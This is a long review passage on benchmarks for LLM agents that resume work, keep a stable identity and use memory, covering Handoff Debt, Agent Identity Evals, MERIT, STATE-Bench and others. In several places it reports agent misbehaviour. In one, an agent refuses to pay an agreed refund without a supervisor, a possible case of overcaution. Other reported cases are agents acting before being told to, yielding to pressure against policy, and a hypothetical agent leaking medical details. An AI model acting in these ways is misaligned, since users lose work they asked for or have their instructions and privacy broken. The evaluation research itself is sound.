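Chen and colleagues' results suggest another reason not to generalise from coding. They gave the resuming agent a summary about a tenth as long as the history it replaced. As they moved the stopping point from 25% to 75% of the run, success on coding tasks rose from 64.0% to 86.1%, but success on web searches fell from 52.9% to 34.6%. An agent's edits remain in the files, while what it learned from a search may exist only in the log. Without a summary, agents resuming coding tasks succeeded 66.7% of the time at the earliest stopping point and 71.9% at the latest, so the summary made no clear difference early on but added about 14 points later.

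### What others can rerun

*Handoff Debt* is easier to rerun than *ContinuityBench*, which used models hosted by OpenAI and Google. For *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki ran open-weight models on their own machines. They also published their code, prompts and random seed, the number that lets others draw the tasks in the same order.

Their interruption points follow rules that a program can apply to a log, such as "the first source edit after a failed check". This removes the need to judge when an agent was halfway through its work and prevents anyone from choosing moments that favour a particular system. The official tests determine success without an LLM judge.

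The seed fixes the choice of tasks but not the models' outputs. The model servers handled up to 16 requests at once, so outputs could vary with the batch, as Thinking Machines Lab explained. If Qwen starts a task again, it may make a different first edit and leave its successor a different problem. For a close rerun, researchers need the saved repositories, logs and notes from the original handoff points. They also need similar hardware, because each takeover is limited to four hours and a slower machine would get less done in that time.

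KC and Budathoki checked some of this variation by running 40 of the Qwen handoffs three times under each view. The median number of events again fell by 43% to 59%. They then let Gemma and Devstral also start the tasks, which produced 6,120 runs. The full log reduced the median for all nine pairs of first agent and successor. This is stronger evidence than a rerun because the successors received new partial work from different models, though the tasks were the same.

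### Changing the model that takes over

How well work resumes also depends on which model takes over. Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026) found that letting another model write only the last turn of a conversation could change the result by −8 to +13 percentage points. *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (Li, Maeda and colleagues, 2026) describes HSC-Bench, which gives six models the same earlier work and handoff points.

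It has two parts. One has 300 tasks in which the receiving model has to identify the code relevant to a software fault. The other has 739 synthetic tasks in which the model continues a conversation, an order-service job or a report on coding work, and a fixed program checks 8 to 17 requirements. Each model works once from the most recent part of the transcript and once from a structured record of facts, commitments and completed actions. Both have the same number of tokens, so the structured record has no advantage in length.

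The structured record helped all six models find relevant code. It preserved 93.0% of the relevant file paths that the first agent had come across, compared with 12.6% for the recent transcript. But models that were good at finding code were not always good at continuing the work. Given the structured record, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite ranked second at finding code and fifth at continuing the work, while GPT-5.4 ranked fourth at finding code and first at continuing the work. A developer who chose a successor by its ability to recover information could therefore choose a model that is worse at continuing the work.

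The results on the continuation tasks are sensitive to small changes in scoring. A model passes a task only if it meets every requirement. Under the original requirements, the structured record raised the pass rate of all six models by 7 to 12 points. When Li and colleagues also required the report to give the correct order status in a second field, five of the six gains became losses of 4 to 10 points. Most of those losses could be due to chance, but only GPT-5.4 still appeared to benefit from the structured record.

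Another requirement barely measures the successor model's own behavior. It is meant to catch repeated updates by allowing at most one address update per order, but it also counts updates made before the handoff. In 15 of the 386 order-service tasks, the first agent had already made more than one, so every successor failed. These inherited failures account for 90 of the about 109 failures with structured records. Li and colleagues' separate count of the successors' own actions is more useful. On 19 tasks where both the structured record and the transcript clearly showed a completed update, the six models repeated it in two of 114 attempts with the structured record and in none with the transcript.

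HSC-Bench is easy to re-score because fixed code does the scoring, but it is harder to rerun than Handoff Debt because its receiving models ran as hosted services. Its coding continuation tasks are scored only on a written report, and no model edits a file or runs a test.

### What a forced stop leaves out

Stopping every agent at the same point makes the comparison fair but leaves out much of what happens in real interruptions. For example, an agent about to wait for an overnight job can prepare for the pause. Hunt and colleagues simulated this with an agent that was moving 10, 50 or 200 database tables and had to leave itself a note. When the agent chose what to write, it resumed correctly in all 20 runs with 10 tables, 15 of 20 with 50, and 1 of 20 with 200. Most failures at 200 tables occurred because the note omitted the number of tables already moved. With a checklist of facts to record,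 the agent succeeded in all 20 runs at every size. However, the checklist named exactly the four facts being tested, and a real agent may not know which facts its successor will need.

A frozen environment also leaves out changes that people make during or after the interruption. *Benchmarking Coding Agents When Users Touch the Code* (Tan, Meng and colleagues, 2026) found that users had changed the code themselves in 59.0% of a set of real coding-agent sessions. When the researchers inserted plausible but wrong edits while agents worked, average success across nine models fell by 7.7 points. Most ordinary edits are presumably less harmful, but a successor agent still has to notice them, especially when its notes describe the files as they were before the edits.

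A successor could pass the official tests while breaking user instructions that were lost in the handoff. In Handoff Debt, every successor receives the original task again, but if a user added "don't touch the payment code" halfway through, that rule might exist only in the log. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) examined what agents lose when they replace their history with a summary. On a task with three rules against cheating, the first summary left out about one rule on average. In real sessions, summaries dropped instructions about how to work, or what to leave alone, about six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

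A real crash may also come between an action and the record of it, such as when the agent books the nurse's third course but stops before saving the confirmation. *Resume Means Resume* (Khan, 2026) tested how five agent frameworks handle such failures, using fixed versions and no language model. After Khan killed its process, LangGraph 1.2.9 repeated work it had already recorded as done. When several processes resumed the same paused approval at once, nearly all of them carried out the approved action. Handoff Debt cannot expose this kind of fault because its harness saves the repository only between completed events.

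## Agent Identity Evals: whether an agent stays the same over time

An agent can resume the nurse's course bookings perfectly and still agree, for no new reason, to give her employer the medical details it once refused to share. *Agent Identity Evals* (Perrier and Bennett, 2025) proposes five measures of an agent's stability over time. It defines an agent's identity as the attributes, such as its name, role and rules, that stay within a chosen distance of their earlier values over a chosen period.

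### The five measures

In the table, d is the distance between two texts, and δ is the largest distance that still counts as a match.

| Measure | Procedure | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiability | Start the agent several times from one prompt and ask who it is | Largest share of answers within δ of one expected description |
| Continuity | Give it facts and ask about them later in the session | Share of correct answers |
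| Consistency | Ask each question in several wordings | Share of pairs of answers within δ of each other, averaged over questions |
| Persistence | Ask about its identity and goals in each session | Average of 1 − d(one session, the next) / (largest d between any two sessions) |
| Recovery | Mislead it, then correct it | 1 − d(corrected, original) / d(misled, original) |

If a misleading prompt moves the agent's answer 0.4 away from the original and a correction brings it back to 0.1, recovery is 1 − 0.1/0.4 = 0.75. The paper defines continuity narrowly. In its example, the agent learns that its ID is 2934 and has to repeat it three steps later, which is an ordinary memory test.

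Perrier and Bennett tried the measures in five experiments with GPT-4o-mini, which also wrote the agent's profile and evaluated its answers. Every score in their table is 0 or 1, with no margin of error, although they describe 30 to 50 trials per condition. Identifiability is 0 in all five experiments. They conclude that the agent could not reliably state its name and role, but they also suggest relaxing the threshold. A model with its name in the prompt can usually repeat it, so an overly strict threshold seems the more likely cause of the zeros.

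The persistence formula pushes scores to extremes because it divides each change by the largest change in the same run. The persistence experiment had two sessions, so there was only one change, which the formula divides by itself. Even a slightly reworded answer therefore scores about 0, and only an identical one scores 1.

With more sessions, the formula can give a higher score to the less stable agent. Suppose one agent moves away from its original description in ten equal steps, all in the same direction. Each step is a tenth of the total distance, so persistence is 0.9, however far the agent moves. Another agent alternates between two nearly identical wordings. It scores 0 because every step equals the largest distance in its run.

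### A drift score worked by hand

Perrier and Bennett measured distances between texts using an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Cosine similarity multiplies two lists number by number, adds the products and divides by the product of the lists' lengths (a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers). A simple drift score is 1 minus this similarity.

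This invented example uses embeddings of two numbers, though real ones have hundreds or thousands. In March the agent says, "I never share her medical details with her employer", which embedding model A converts to (3, 4). In September it says, "I always share her medical details with her employer", which the model converts to (4, 3). Both vectors have length 5, so the similarity is (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / (5 × 5) = 0.96, and the drift is only 0.04.

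Suppose it had instead said, "Her health records stay between us", and model A had produced (5, 0). The similarity would be (3 × 5 + 4 × 0) / 25 = 0.6, a drift of 0.40. Embedding model B gives the two September sentences the opposite lists:

| September statement | Rule kept? | Drift, model A | Drift, model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| I always share her medical details with her employer | No | 0.04 | 0.40 |
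| Her health records stay between us | Yes | 0.40 | 0.04 |

If the threshold is 0.1, embedding model A passes the reversal and fails the harmless paraphrase, while model B does the opposite. A drift score therefore means little without the exact embedding model and threshold. Perrier and Bennett acknowledge that embedding distance may miss contradictions.

The choice of questions also affects how much drift is measured. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models for drift during long coding sessions, using an LLM judge instead of embeddings. Its main analysis uses five questions about the agent's coding. With the full set of 25, which also covers subjects such as experiences and preferences, the drift was smaller for 22 of the 23 models. *Nautilus Compass* (2026) uses cosine similarity, but it compares the user's prompt with sample texts of good and bad behaviour, so its "drift score" can change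 before the agent has replied.

An agent that always gives the same self-description has a drift of 0 under any embedding model, because identical texts get identical embeddings. It could promise every month never to share the nurse's details and send them anyway. A program that answered every question with the expected self-description would score 1 on four of Perrier and Bennett's five measures, and only its answers to the recall questions would reveal the problem.

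### The Narrative Continuity Test

Natangelo (2025), in *The Narrative Continuity Test*, explicitly rejects exact repetition as evidence of continuity. Earlier commitments have to constrain later behaviour beyond what the current prompt would produce by itself. Where ATANT's seven properties mostly concern stored state, Natangelo's five dimensions also cover goals and manner:

- **Situated memory:** an allergy mentioned in the first session affects a meal plan in the fifth, without a reminder.
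- **Goal persistence:** accuracy and safety keep their priority when the user pushes for a more agreeable answer.
- **Autonomous self-correction:** the agent notices its own errors, and its corrections last.
- **Stylistic and semantic stability:** its tone and positions do not change without a reason.
- **Persona and role continuity:** an assistant that only explains medical information does not start prescribing antibiotics.

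The framework requires all five together but sets no scoring rule or pass mark. It doesn't specify whether a test should last days, weeks or months. It also warns against demanding zero errors, since an agent that never corrects itself may not be checking for mistakes.

Some of Natangelo's examples fit the idea only loosely. Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger about a refund policy that did not exist, which Natangelo interprets partly as a failure of role continuity. But the account doesn't show that the chatbot had ever behaved differently, so it may have been consistently wrong. A usable test would have to record an earlier commitment and compare later actions with it.

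### What agents say and what they do

In a November 2026 experiment, Kang, Hsu and colleagues made this comparison for agents whose underlying model changes (*Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*). They gave three open-weight models the same persona and memories. In each of 5,760 runs, the agent first said how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure, then made a choice in a workplace scenario, and finally responded to a challenge.

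An LLM judge rated the stated commitment at least 4 out of 5 in every run. After the challenge, however, the share of choices that followed policy was 97.1% for Gemma, 94.5% for DeepSeek and 93.8% for GLM. The persona and memories had raised Gemma's rate by 5.8 points but made no clear difference to the other two, so the same files did not produce the same behaviour in all three models.

To measure ordinary variation, Kang and colleagues also reloaded each model with the same files, which changed its rate by less than a point. Swapping GLM and Gemma changed the rate by 3.3 points. Swapping Gemma and DeepSeek changed it by 2.5, though the interval for that change (0.1 to 5.3) barely excludes zero. GLM and DeepSeek differed by only 0.7 points, which Kang and colleagues count as preserved identity. That conclusion is too strong, because two models can have the same overall rate but break the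 rules in different scenarios. Comparing their individual decisions would show whether they did.

### Persistence scores from an agent's records

Self-descriptions can be misleading even when the model stays the same. *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (Perrier and Bennett, 2026) therefore proposes calculating persistence from logs of the agent's internal state. The evaluator breaks the agent's identity into ingredients, such as its name, role and privacy rule, and turns each into a condition that a program can check. For example, the text of the privacy rule must be in the context window. A rule in the memory store that the agent has not retrieved does not count as active, because it cannot affect the next action.

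The program then groups the agent's steps into windows and calculates two scores:

- **Weak persistence** is the share of windows in which every ingredient is active at some step.
- **Strong persistence** is the share of windows in which all the ingredients are active at the same step.

Suppose each window has three steps, with only the name active at the first, only the role at the second and only the privacy rule at the third. Weak persistence is then 1 and strong persistence is 0. The agent can answer separate questions about the name, role and privacy rule, but it never has all three together when it makes a decision. Perrier and Bennett describe this as the difference between "talking like a stable self" and "being organized like one".

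Fixed code can calculate both scores from saved logs, but the paper reports no experiments. Strong persistence has two gaps. First, a window passes if all the ingredients are active together at any step, even if the privacy rule is no longer active when the agent emails the employer. Using one-step windows at each important action would fix this. Second, an active rule may still have no effect. Kang and colleagues' agents broke the policy in 3% to 6% of runs even though it was in their prompts.

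### How agents age

*Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) studies how an agent's reliability falls over a long deployment, even if its model never changes. Its benchmark, AgingBench, appeared in May 2026 and has since been revised substantially. The University of Texas at Austin's project page of the same name describes the first version, which has seven scenarios and 14 models. The revised paper has six scenarios, ten memory systems and six models, so combining figures from the two would be misleading.

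The main tests use generated histories of 50 sessions. The user states a set of facts in the first eight sessions, and later sessions add similar facts about other people. Some other details about the user keep changing. At ten checkpoints, the harness freezes the memory and asks a fixed set of questions, and code marks the answers without an LLM judge. Zhu and colleagues separate four kinds of loss. The table gives results with gpt-6-luna for a system that searches the original text, one that keeps its own notes, and one that folds older sessions into a summary.

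| Loss | Calculation | Search | Notes | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compression | Share of facts missing from memory at session 50 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.97 |
| Interference | Fall in accuracy since session 8 on facts still in memory | 0.37 | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| Revision | Share of changed facts answered with the wrong version | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Maintenance | Extra share of facts lost after another model takes over the memory at session 30 | 0.00 | 0.18 | −0.01 |

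The search system kept everything but returned the wrong records more and more often. The summary included updated facts but lost almost every fact that stayed the same. The notes worked well until the weaker gpt-4o-mini started maintaining them. In a separate run where gpt-4o-mini maintained the notes throughout, it deleted 86 of them in one update and left five.

The harness traces the causes of lost accuracy by supplying first the right stored records and then the original conversation, much as Goyal and Ray did. Suppose accuracy is 60% normally, 80% with the right records and 95% with the original conversation. Retrieval then accounts for 20 points of the loss, writing to memory for 15, and the model's use of the evidence for the last 5.

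In one real case, six of seven systems named the wrong bank for a user's budgeting app because they confused the app with someone else's. Perfect retrieval corrected three of them. The other three needed the original conversation because their stored records had lost either the bank's name or its link to the app.

Zhu and colleagues say that this method points to a likely stage but does not prove a unique cause. Supplying the evidence directly also removes distracting text, which complicates the diagnosis. At session 50, the model reading Mem0's memory failed on 2% of questions when given clean evidence, but on 20% when the same evidence was mixed with what Mem0 had retrieved. Some failures are also not caused by lost records. When asked how many values a fact had had, gpt-6-luna, with the full history in its context, was right 92% of the time when there were six values but only 6% of the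 time when there were 30.

AgingBench tests recall, but its method could also help explain why the agent is now willing to share the nurse's medical details. If the agent refuses again once the harness restores the March conversation, the memory system probably caused the change. If it still agrees, the problem is in how the model uses the information it is given.

### Faults and legitimate changes

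Distance scores treat all changes alike, whether they are correct or not. If the nurse tells the agent in August that her employer may see her vaccination record, the agent should send it in September, and continuing to refuse would be a fault. Without her permission, the agent should continue to refuse, and sending the record would be a fault.

Natangelo accepts a change if the context justifies it and the agent announces it. This rule is sensible, but a language model can produce a plausible reason for almost any change, so the harness should check that the history contains the permission. A benchmark could pair cases in which the user authorises a change with cases in which someone only applies pressure. This would detect both agents that never change and agents that give in to everybody.

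Changes that nobody requested are harder to judge. In *MicroVerse* (2026), 25 simulated agents can rewrite their own identity profiles after reflecting on events, while the program keeps the originals for comparison. Of the 111 moral boundaries that agents added in a pilot, 27 concerned self-deception. A benchmark has to state in advance whether the developers wanted agents to write their own rules, because that determines whether a new boundary is learning or drift. Even an improvement can count as drift, as when replacing GLM with Gemma in Kang and colleagues' test made the agent follow policy more often.

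### Whether these scores measure identity

The argument for the word "identity" is mainly practical. Someone who tests an agent in March and relies on it in September needs to know whether the test still applies. Natangelo adds that scoring memory, goals and tone separately can miss an agent's failure to maintain all three together. Perrier and Bennett's definition also suits different agents, because the evaluator chooses which attributes matter and for how long.

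That flexibility also lets a developer choose attributes that rarely change. A more basic objection is that similarity and identity are different. Two copies of an agent may give identical answers but have different users and have made different promises. An agent may also answer very differently after months of learning and still be bound by its earlier promises.

Perrier and Bennett's persistence score allows the evaluator to restart the agent from the same prompt with no saved memory, but Natangelo does not accept this as continuity. In Perrier and Bennett's persistence experiment, the agent scored 1 both with and without a memory of the previous session, although its plans were better without one. The score therefore did not show whether anything had carried over or how well the agent would work. "Stability of self-description" would be a more accurate name for the score, and "policy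 compliance after a model swap" would describe what Kang and colleagues measured.

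## MERIT and STATE-Bench: whether memory changes what an agent does

An agent can repeat a remembered fact and still fail to act on it. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* gives the example of a traveller who asks for a quiet hotel room. The agent replies that it has added the request, but the booking's special-requests field is still empty. A judge that read only the conversation might pass this run, but a check of the booking's end state would fail it.

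MERIT, a benchmark from July 2026, tests memory with end-state checks. In *When Does Memory Help?*, Mishra and Mishra (2026) object that LoCoMo and LongMemEval test whether a system can answer questions about old conversations, not whether the agent then takes the right action. Their tasks come from customer support, IT operations and personal assistance.

### One refund through MERIT

MERIT groups its sessions, or episodes, into arcs of four to six that concern the same people and records. The following arc is invented, but it follows MERIT's rules for customer support:

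1. The nurse reports that her new work shoes arrived scuffed. She and the agent settle on a partial refund of $18.40, and she tells it not to pay yet. This episode plants the fact.
2. They raise the amount to $23.15, which updates the fact.
3. She asks when another order will arrive. The agent can look this up, so the episode is independent of memory.
4. She asks the agent to send the refund they agreed on. This is the probe, the episode that needs the fact.

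A program then looks for a refund of $23.15 in the database. The agent fails if it refunds $18.40, or if it promises $23.15 without calling the refund tool. MERIT's easy probes need one unchanged fact, medium probes need several, and an arc with an update belongs to the hard tier.

The probe tests memory only if the agent can't find $23.15 anywhere else. So when MERIT generates an arc, a leak check searches the probe's inputs and the starting database for the amount. The generator also keeps each such value unique within an arc, because in early versions one task sometimes revealed the answer to another.

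A model can also know the answers from its training. *MemGym* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that leading models scored 0.70 to 0.85 on its research questions without memory, because they already knew the facts. Replacing the names, numbers and dates with invented ones reduced those scores almost to zero. MERIT's refund amounts are arbitrary, so training would not help.

Early trials of MERIT exposed another leak. Some agents paid the refund in the first episode, although the customer had told them to wait. The database was already correct when the probe began, so the program passed agents that did nothing during the probe. Mishra and Mishra now count a success only if the check changes from false to true during the probe.

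This rule has a small drawback. In the first 9,940 episodes, 22 probes began with the correct state already in place, and all of them count as failures. An agent that noticed the earlier payment and rightly declined to pay twice would also fail. Reporting such cases separately would be fairer.

### The four measures

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Task success | Tasks that end in the correct state / all tasks |
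| Utilisation | Of the probes where memory supplied every gold value, the share where the agent's tool calls contain them all |
| Stale-record harm | Task success with clean memory − task success with corrupted memory |
| Added success per added dollar | (Success with memory − success without) / (cost with memory − cost without) |

For example, an episode in the easy customer-support tier costs $0.00046 without memory and $0.00066 with a store of extracted facts. Success on the probes rises from 0 to 1, so the last measure is 1 / 0.00020, or about 5,000 (4,839 with unrounded costs). Giving the agent the full text of every earlier episode costs $0.00126, so even perfect success would yield only 1 / 0.00080, or 1,250.

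These figures are more useful for comparing systems than for budgeting. The gain applies only to probes, while the cost appears to be an average over all episodes, so the figures probably overstate the extra successes per dollar. Mishra and Mishra say their finding that full history is never the most economical choice doesn't depend on prices. That is true if all prices change by the same proportion, but a discount on repeated input, for example, would reduce the cost of full history most. Any of these memories also adds only a fraction of a cent per task, so a wrong refund would matter far more to most businesses.

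### What memory changed

Without memory, GPT-4.1-mini completed none of the probes across all nine combinations of field and difficulty. It completed 83% to 100% of the independent tasks, so it could use the tools and lacked only the facts. On the easy tier, every memory design raised the success rate on the probes by 55 to 100 percentage points.

The designs differed most on updated facts. This table gives success on hard probes in customer support, IT operations and personal assistance, in that order. The GPT-4.1-mini figures are averages of three runs.

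| Memory design | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search by similarity | 0.70 / 0.38 / 0.37 | 0.70 / 0.45 / 0.60 | 0.90 / 0.95 / 0.30 |
| Summary rewritten after each episode | 0.98 / 0.80 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 0.90 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Fact store that overwrites old values | 0.93 / 0.90 / 0.90 | 1.00 / 1.00 / 0.90 | 1.00 / 1.00 / 0.70 |

The search system returns both $18.40 and $23.15 without showing which is newer. The other two designs usually drop the old amount when they store the new one. Full history keeps both amounts in order, and all three models scored 1.00 with it. Adding dates to the search results might therefore remove much of the gap, but Mishra and Mishra did not test this.

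The summary's success may also depend on the arcs being short. MERIT's arcs have at most six episodes, too few to show the heavy loss of facts that AgingBench found in summaries by the 50th session.

The search system was also the least stable. On the hard customer-support probes, its three runs with GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.45, 0.90 and 0.75. The scores are all multiples of 0.05, which suggests about 20 probes per run. With so few probes and such different scores, a developer who ran the test once could have concluded that the system was poor or that it was very good.

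The agent often failed even when retrieval worked. In 55 hard probes, the search system gave GPT-4.1-mini the latest value, but the model acted on it in only 30 (55%). In the others, it might use the old value, average the two or ask the customer. Asking would be sensible in a real shop, but it doesn't complete the task here. The 55% is slightly too low because the scoring program sometimes missed a value that the agent did use, often because the agent had reformatted it. A person who checked 100 episodes agreed with the program on 93, and the other seven were all misses of this kind.

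Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model, scored only 0.75 on the hard customer-support tier even with the full history. It quoted the new refund amount correctly but declined to pay it without a supervisor's confirmation, because the only evidence for the increase was its own earlier messages repeating what the customer had said. Mishra and Mishra accept that this may be the right behaviour, since a fraudster could also talk an agent into a higher refund over several sessions. They advise comparing each memory system with the same model's full-history score to separate this caution from forgetting. Claude Sonnet 5 did not show this reluctance. It scored 1.00 with the full history, with the summary and with the fact store, and 0.75 with the search system.

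### Harm from stale records

An outdated record can be worse than none, because the agent may confidently pay the wrong amount. To measure this, Mishra and Mishra added outdated, contradictory or irrelevant records to the customer-support memories at set rates. Outdated records at a rate of 30% had the largest effect, lowering success by 0.25 for a hybrid of the fact store and similarity search. This was the only harm that remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

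The hybrid also did worse than the fact store alone on updated facts in all three fields. Its search half brought back old values that the fact store had overwritten. Developers sometimes combine two memory designs to get the strengths of both, and this result is a good reason to test the combination separately.

### One design, two implementations

Mishra and Mishra built two versions of each design themselves instead of testing products such as Mem0, so that differences in prompts and tuning would not obscure the effect of the design. The first versions were simple: they extracted facts with hand-written text patterns, made summaries by truncating old text, and searched by keyword. The second versions used language models to extract facts and write summaries, and embeddings to search.

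On hard customer-support probes, the summary's score rose from 0.00 to 1.00, but the first version had cut off the facts the agent needed, so it was hardly a fair test of summaries. The fact store gives a better comparison because both versions were serious attempts. On medium IT tasks, its score fell from 1.00 to 0.40 when a language model replaced the patterns, because the model missed configuration details that the patterns had caught. The language-model version also seemed more vulnerable to stale records, losing 0.20 at the 30% rate where the patterns had lost at most 0.05, though this loss was not significant after correction.

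Readers can therefore infer little about any particular fact store from a benchmark result for "a fact store". MERIT's best-supported finding about designs is that search handles updated facts poorly. This weakness appeared in both versions and with every model tested.

### The free mode and the paid models

MERIT can run its whole test grid with a mock model, a fixed program that stands in for the language model. This costs nothing and gives the same output every time. Outsiders can use these mock runs and 62 automated tests to check that the arcs generate correctly, the leak check works and the harness runs from start to finish. Mock runs can't show whether memory helps, and Mishra and Mishra never report their results as findings.

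The real results depend on models that OpenAI and Anthropic host, including GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini. OpenAI will withdraw both in January, along with LongMemEval's official judge. GPT-4.1-mini was the main agent and also wrote the summaries and extracted the facts for the other models in the main comparison. After January, anyone can re-score the published logs, but few people will be able to rerun the original study. Developers can still replicate it with other models, including open-weight ones on their own machines. The full set of 23,440 episodes cost $42.57, so a developer can easily afford a rerun for comparison before January.

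### STATE-Bench and pass^5

An agent cannot pass a MERIT probe without memory. STATE-Bench, which Microsoft released in May 2026, instead tests whether experience makes an agent better at work it can already attempt. *Introducing STATE-Bench* describes 450 tasks in travel, customer support and shopping. Each task has its own database and a customer with a problem. A language model plays the customer, follows detailed rules and gives information only when the agent asks for it. Microsoft estimates that the simulated customer accounts for about 1% of the variation in results.

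When a task requires a change to the database, fixed code compares the final state with the correct one. For tasks about procedure or information, an LLM judge decides whether the agent followed the expected process. Another judge rates the customer's experience in every conversation from 1 to 5, including whether the agent asked for consent before acting. The database scores are therefore much easier to reproduce than the judges' scores.

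Microsoft's *STATE-Bench* documentation (2026) describes a separate memory track, which supplies records of earlier training tasks. A memory system can extract lessons from these records and pass them to the agent, such as checking the fare rules before quoting a cancellation fee. The track tests memory for how to do a job, so a good score would not show that an agent remembers a specific fact such as the nurse's $23.15.

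Microsoft runs each task five times. The average success rate is called pass@1, and pass^5 is the share of tasks that succeed on all five runs. If an agent has an 80% chance of completing every task and the runs are independent, its pass^5 is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Raising the chance to 85% raises pass^5 to 44%, so pass^5 makes modest gains in reliability easy to see.

But two agents with the same average can have very different pass^5 scores. If an agent always completes half the tasks and has a 60% chance of completing each of the others, its average is still 80%, but its pass^5 is (1 + 0.6⁵) / 2 = 54%, so developers should report both numbers. Pass^5 is also sensitive to the judge's mistakes. A judge that wrongly fails 1% of good runs would fail about 5% of the tasks that an agent always completes, because it judges each task five times.

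With GPT-5.1 and no memory, about 30% of travel tasks succeeded on all five runs. Microsoft presents this inconsistency as the kind of failure that memory should reduce. *Making agent memory more reliable, transparent, and production-ready* (Microsoft, 2026) reports an improvement of about 5% on STATE-Bench and tau-bench with the company's own memory product. This could mean five percentage points or 5% of the earlier score, which would raise a base of 30% to 35% or 31.5%. Microsoft sells the product and wrote one of the tests, so an independent run would be stronger evidence.

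### The floor, the ceiling and the full history

A memory score is hard to interpret by itself. Three controls on the same model and tasks make it more informative:

- The no-memory control supplies only the task and shows how far the model gets by guessing or from its training.
- The full-history control supplies everything that happened earlier and shows whether the agent needed a memory system.
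- The gold-evidence control supplies only the passages that contain the answer, and gives an approximate ceiling for any memory system.

*Memory Tax* (He, Zhoubian and colleagues, 2026) tested all three on LongMemEval-S, alongside 11 memory systems and simple retrieval, which searches the original text and searches again if the first results look insufficient. The table gives accuracy in percent.

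| Condition | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.6-27B | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 9.0 | 9.0 | 17.6 |
| Full history | 58.6 | 68.4 | 84.0 |
| Best of the 11 memory systems | 71.0 | 79.4 | 84.0 |
| Simple retrieval | 72.2 | 81.4 | 90.0 |
| Gold evidence | 73.4 | 84.6 | 92.8 |

With Qwen3.6-27B, the floor and ceiling are 75.6 points apart. The best memory system covers 70.4 of those points, or 93%, while simple retrieval covers 96%. A more elaborate system could therefore improve on simple retrieval by only about three points, so LongMemEval-S can hardly show whether the added complexity is worthwhile.

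Whether full history beats a memory system depends on the model. Nine of the 11 memory systems did better than the full history with the small Qwen3.5-4B, but none did with GPT-5.6 Luna. Luna's tie at 84.0 is only approximate, because the memory systems answered a sample of 100 questions, while scores such as 17.6% and 92.8% must come from a different number. On MINT-Eval, a harder test with many similar facts that interfere with one another, Luna scored 39.7% with the full history and 38.4% with the best memory system.

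The same thing happens with records of an agent's work, which contain code, web pages and database queries instead of chat. *AMA-Bench* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tests memory with 2,496 questions about such records. Qwen3-32B answered 51.8% correctly with the full history and 46.1% with the best existing memory system. Only the paper's own system did better than the full history, at 57.2%. In a second set of tests with generated records, the full history became much less effective beyond 32,000 tokens. Full history is thus a strong alternative to a memory system for short tasks such as MERIT's, but a weaker one for an agent that has worked for months.

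As in AgingBench, gold evidence can show where a system loses information. In a simulated grid world, Zhao and colleagues' model answered 46% of questions correctly from the original evidence, so even a perfect memory system would leave it wrong more than half the time. HippoRAG2, a graph-based system, needs better retrieval: the model scored 37% when it had the right stored records, but only 21% when HippoRAG2 had to find them. MemoryBank, which stores condensed notes, scored 27% and 26% in the same two tests, so it loses information mostly during writing.

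### Whether questions can stand in for actions

Developers could skip the slower, more complicated action tests if answers to questions predicted success at tasks. Zhao and colleagues found evidence that they do. They gave the same agent six different memories, including the full history, and compared its accuracy on questions with its success at tasks. The correlation was 0.96 in TextWorld, a text adventure game, and 0.98 in Spider2, a set of database tasks.

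The correlation is based on only six memories, however, and in TextWorld two of them produce most of it. The other four scored between 11.6% and 13.9% on questions, but their task success ranged from 27.5% to 37.5%. Questions seem good enough to tell a strong memory from a weak one, but not to choose between similar ones. They would also not detect the failure that MERIT found, in which an agent has the right amount in front of it but pays the wrong one.

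### Turning memory off for the same agent

*PAST-Bench* (Xue, Ding and colleagues, 2026) runs each test episode twice, once with access to what the agent saved earlier and once without, keeping the prompt, tools, grader and random seed the same. In one case, the agent learns that outside observers may appear in meeting summaries but must not receive the original notes. In a later session, a user asks it to share a note with "the people who should receive it". An agent that doesn't consult its memory sends the note to an observer.

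The benchmark has 26 such scenarios with 204 episodes, covering remembered facts, procedures, searches for earlier evidence, and updates. Scores run from 0 to 1. Memory raised the score of Hermes, an open agent framework, by 0.13 to 0.24 across seven models. With MiniMax-M2.7, for example, the score rose from 0.53 to 0.66. Memory can also make an agent worse. With the same model, it lowered the score of Agent-Zero, another framework, by 0.08 overall and by 0.27 on remembered facts.

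Unlike MERIT's probes, these tasks are partly solvable without memory. The scoring formula also gives 80% of the weight to the quality of the work and 20% to recovery from tool errors, so a run with no tool errors gets 0.2 even if its result is useless. This affects the raw scores more than the gain, because both runs can earn the same 0.2.

Xue and colleagues also check whether a gain came from using memory as intended. They look for evidence that the agent saved the right record, retrieved it and applied it. Hermes and another framework, nanobot, both gained 0.13, but Hermes scored 0.64 on this check and nanobot 0.57. Deleting the saved record and running the task again would give stronger evidence, which they suggest for future work.

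Small differences between frameworks are not reliable. Xue and colleagues' improved version of Hermes gained 0.15, compared with 0.13 for the original, but three runs of each varied by 0.04 to 0.06, and Xue and colleagues do not claim an overall improvement. Scores on the open-ended tasks also depend on an LLM judge. On 48 samples, its score was within 0.25 of the average human score only 69% of the time, while two human graders were that close to each other 98% of the time.

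The same method works for a single stored record. *What Is This Memory Useful For?* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested a model on questions about past web sessions with and without one particular record, keeping the surrounding filler text the same. Records that contained the answer raised accuracy by 0.33 more than comparable records that did not. The study had no placebo (an irrelevant record of the same length), and moving the added record changed 10% of the individual results. The average effect is therefore more reliable than the result for any one record.

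Yang and colleagues found no measurable benefit on two coding benchmarks, even when they supplied the original text of the memory. But in Handoff Debt, logs of earlier coding work clearly saved effort. This may be because those logs described the same unfinished task, while Yang and colleagues' scientific-coding test passed routines from one problem to another.

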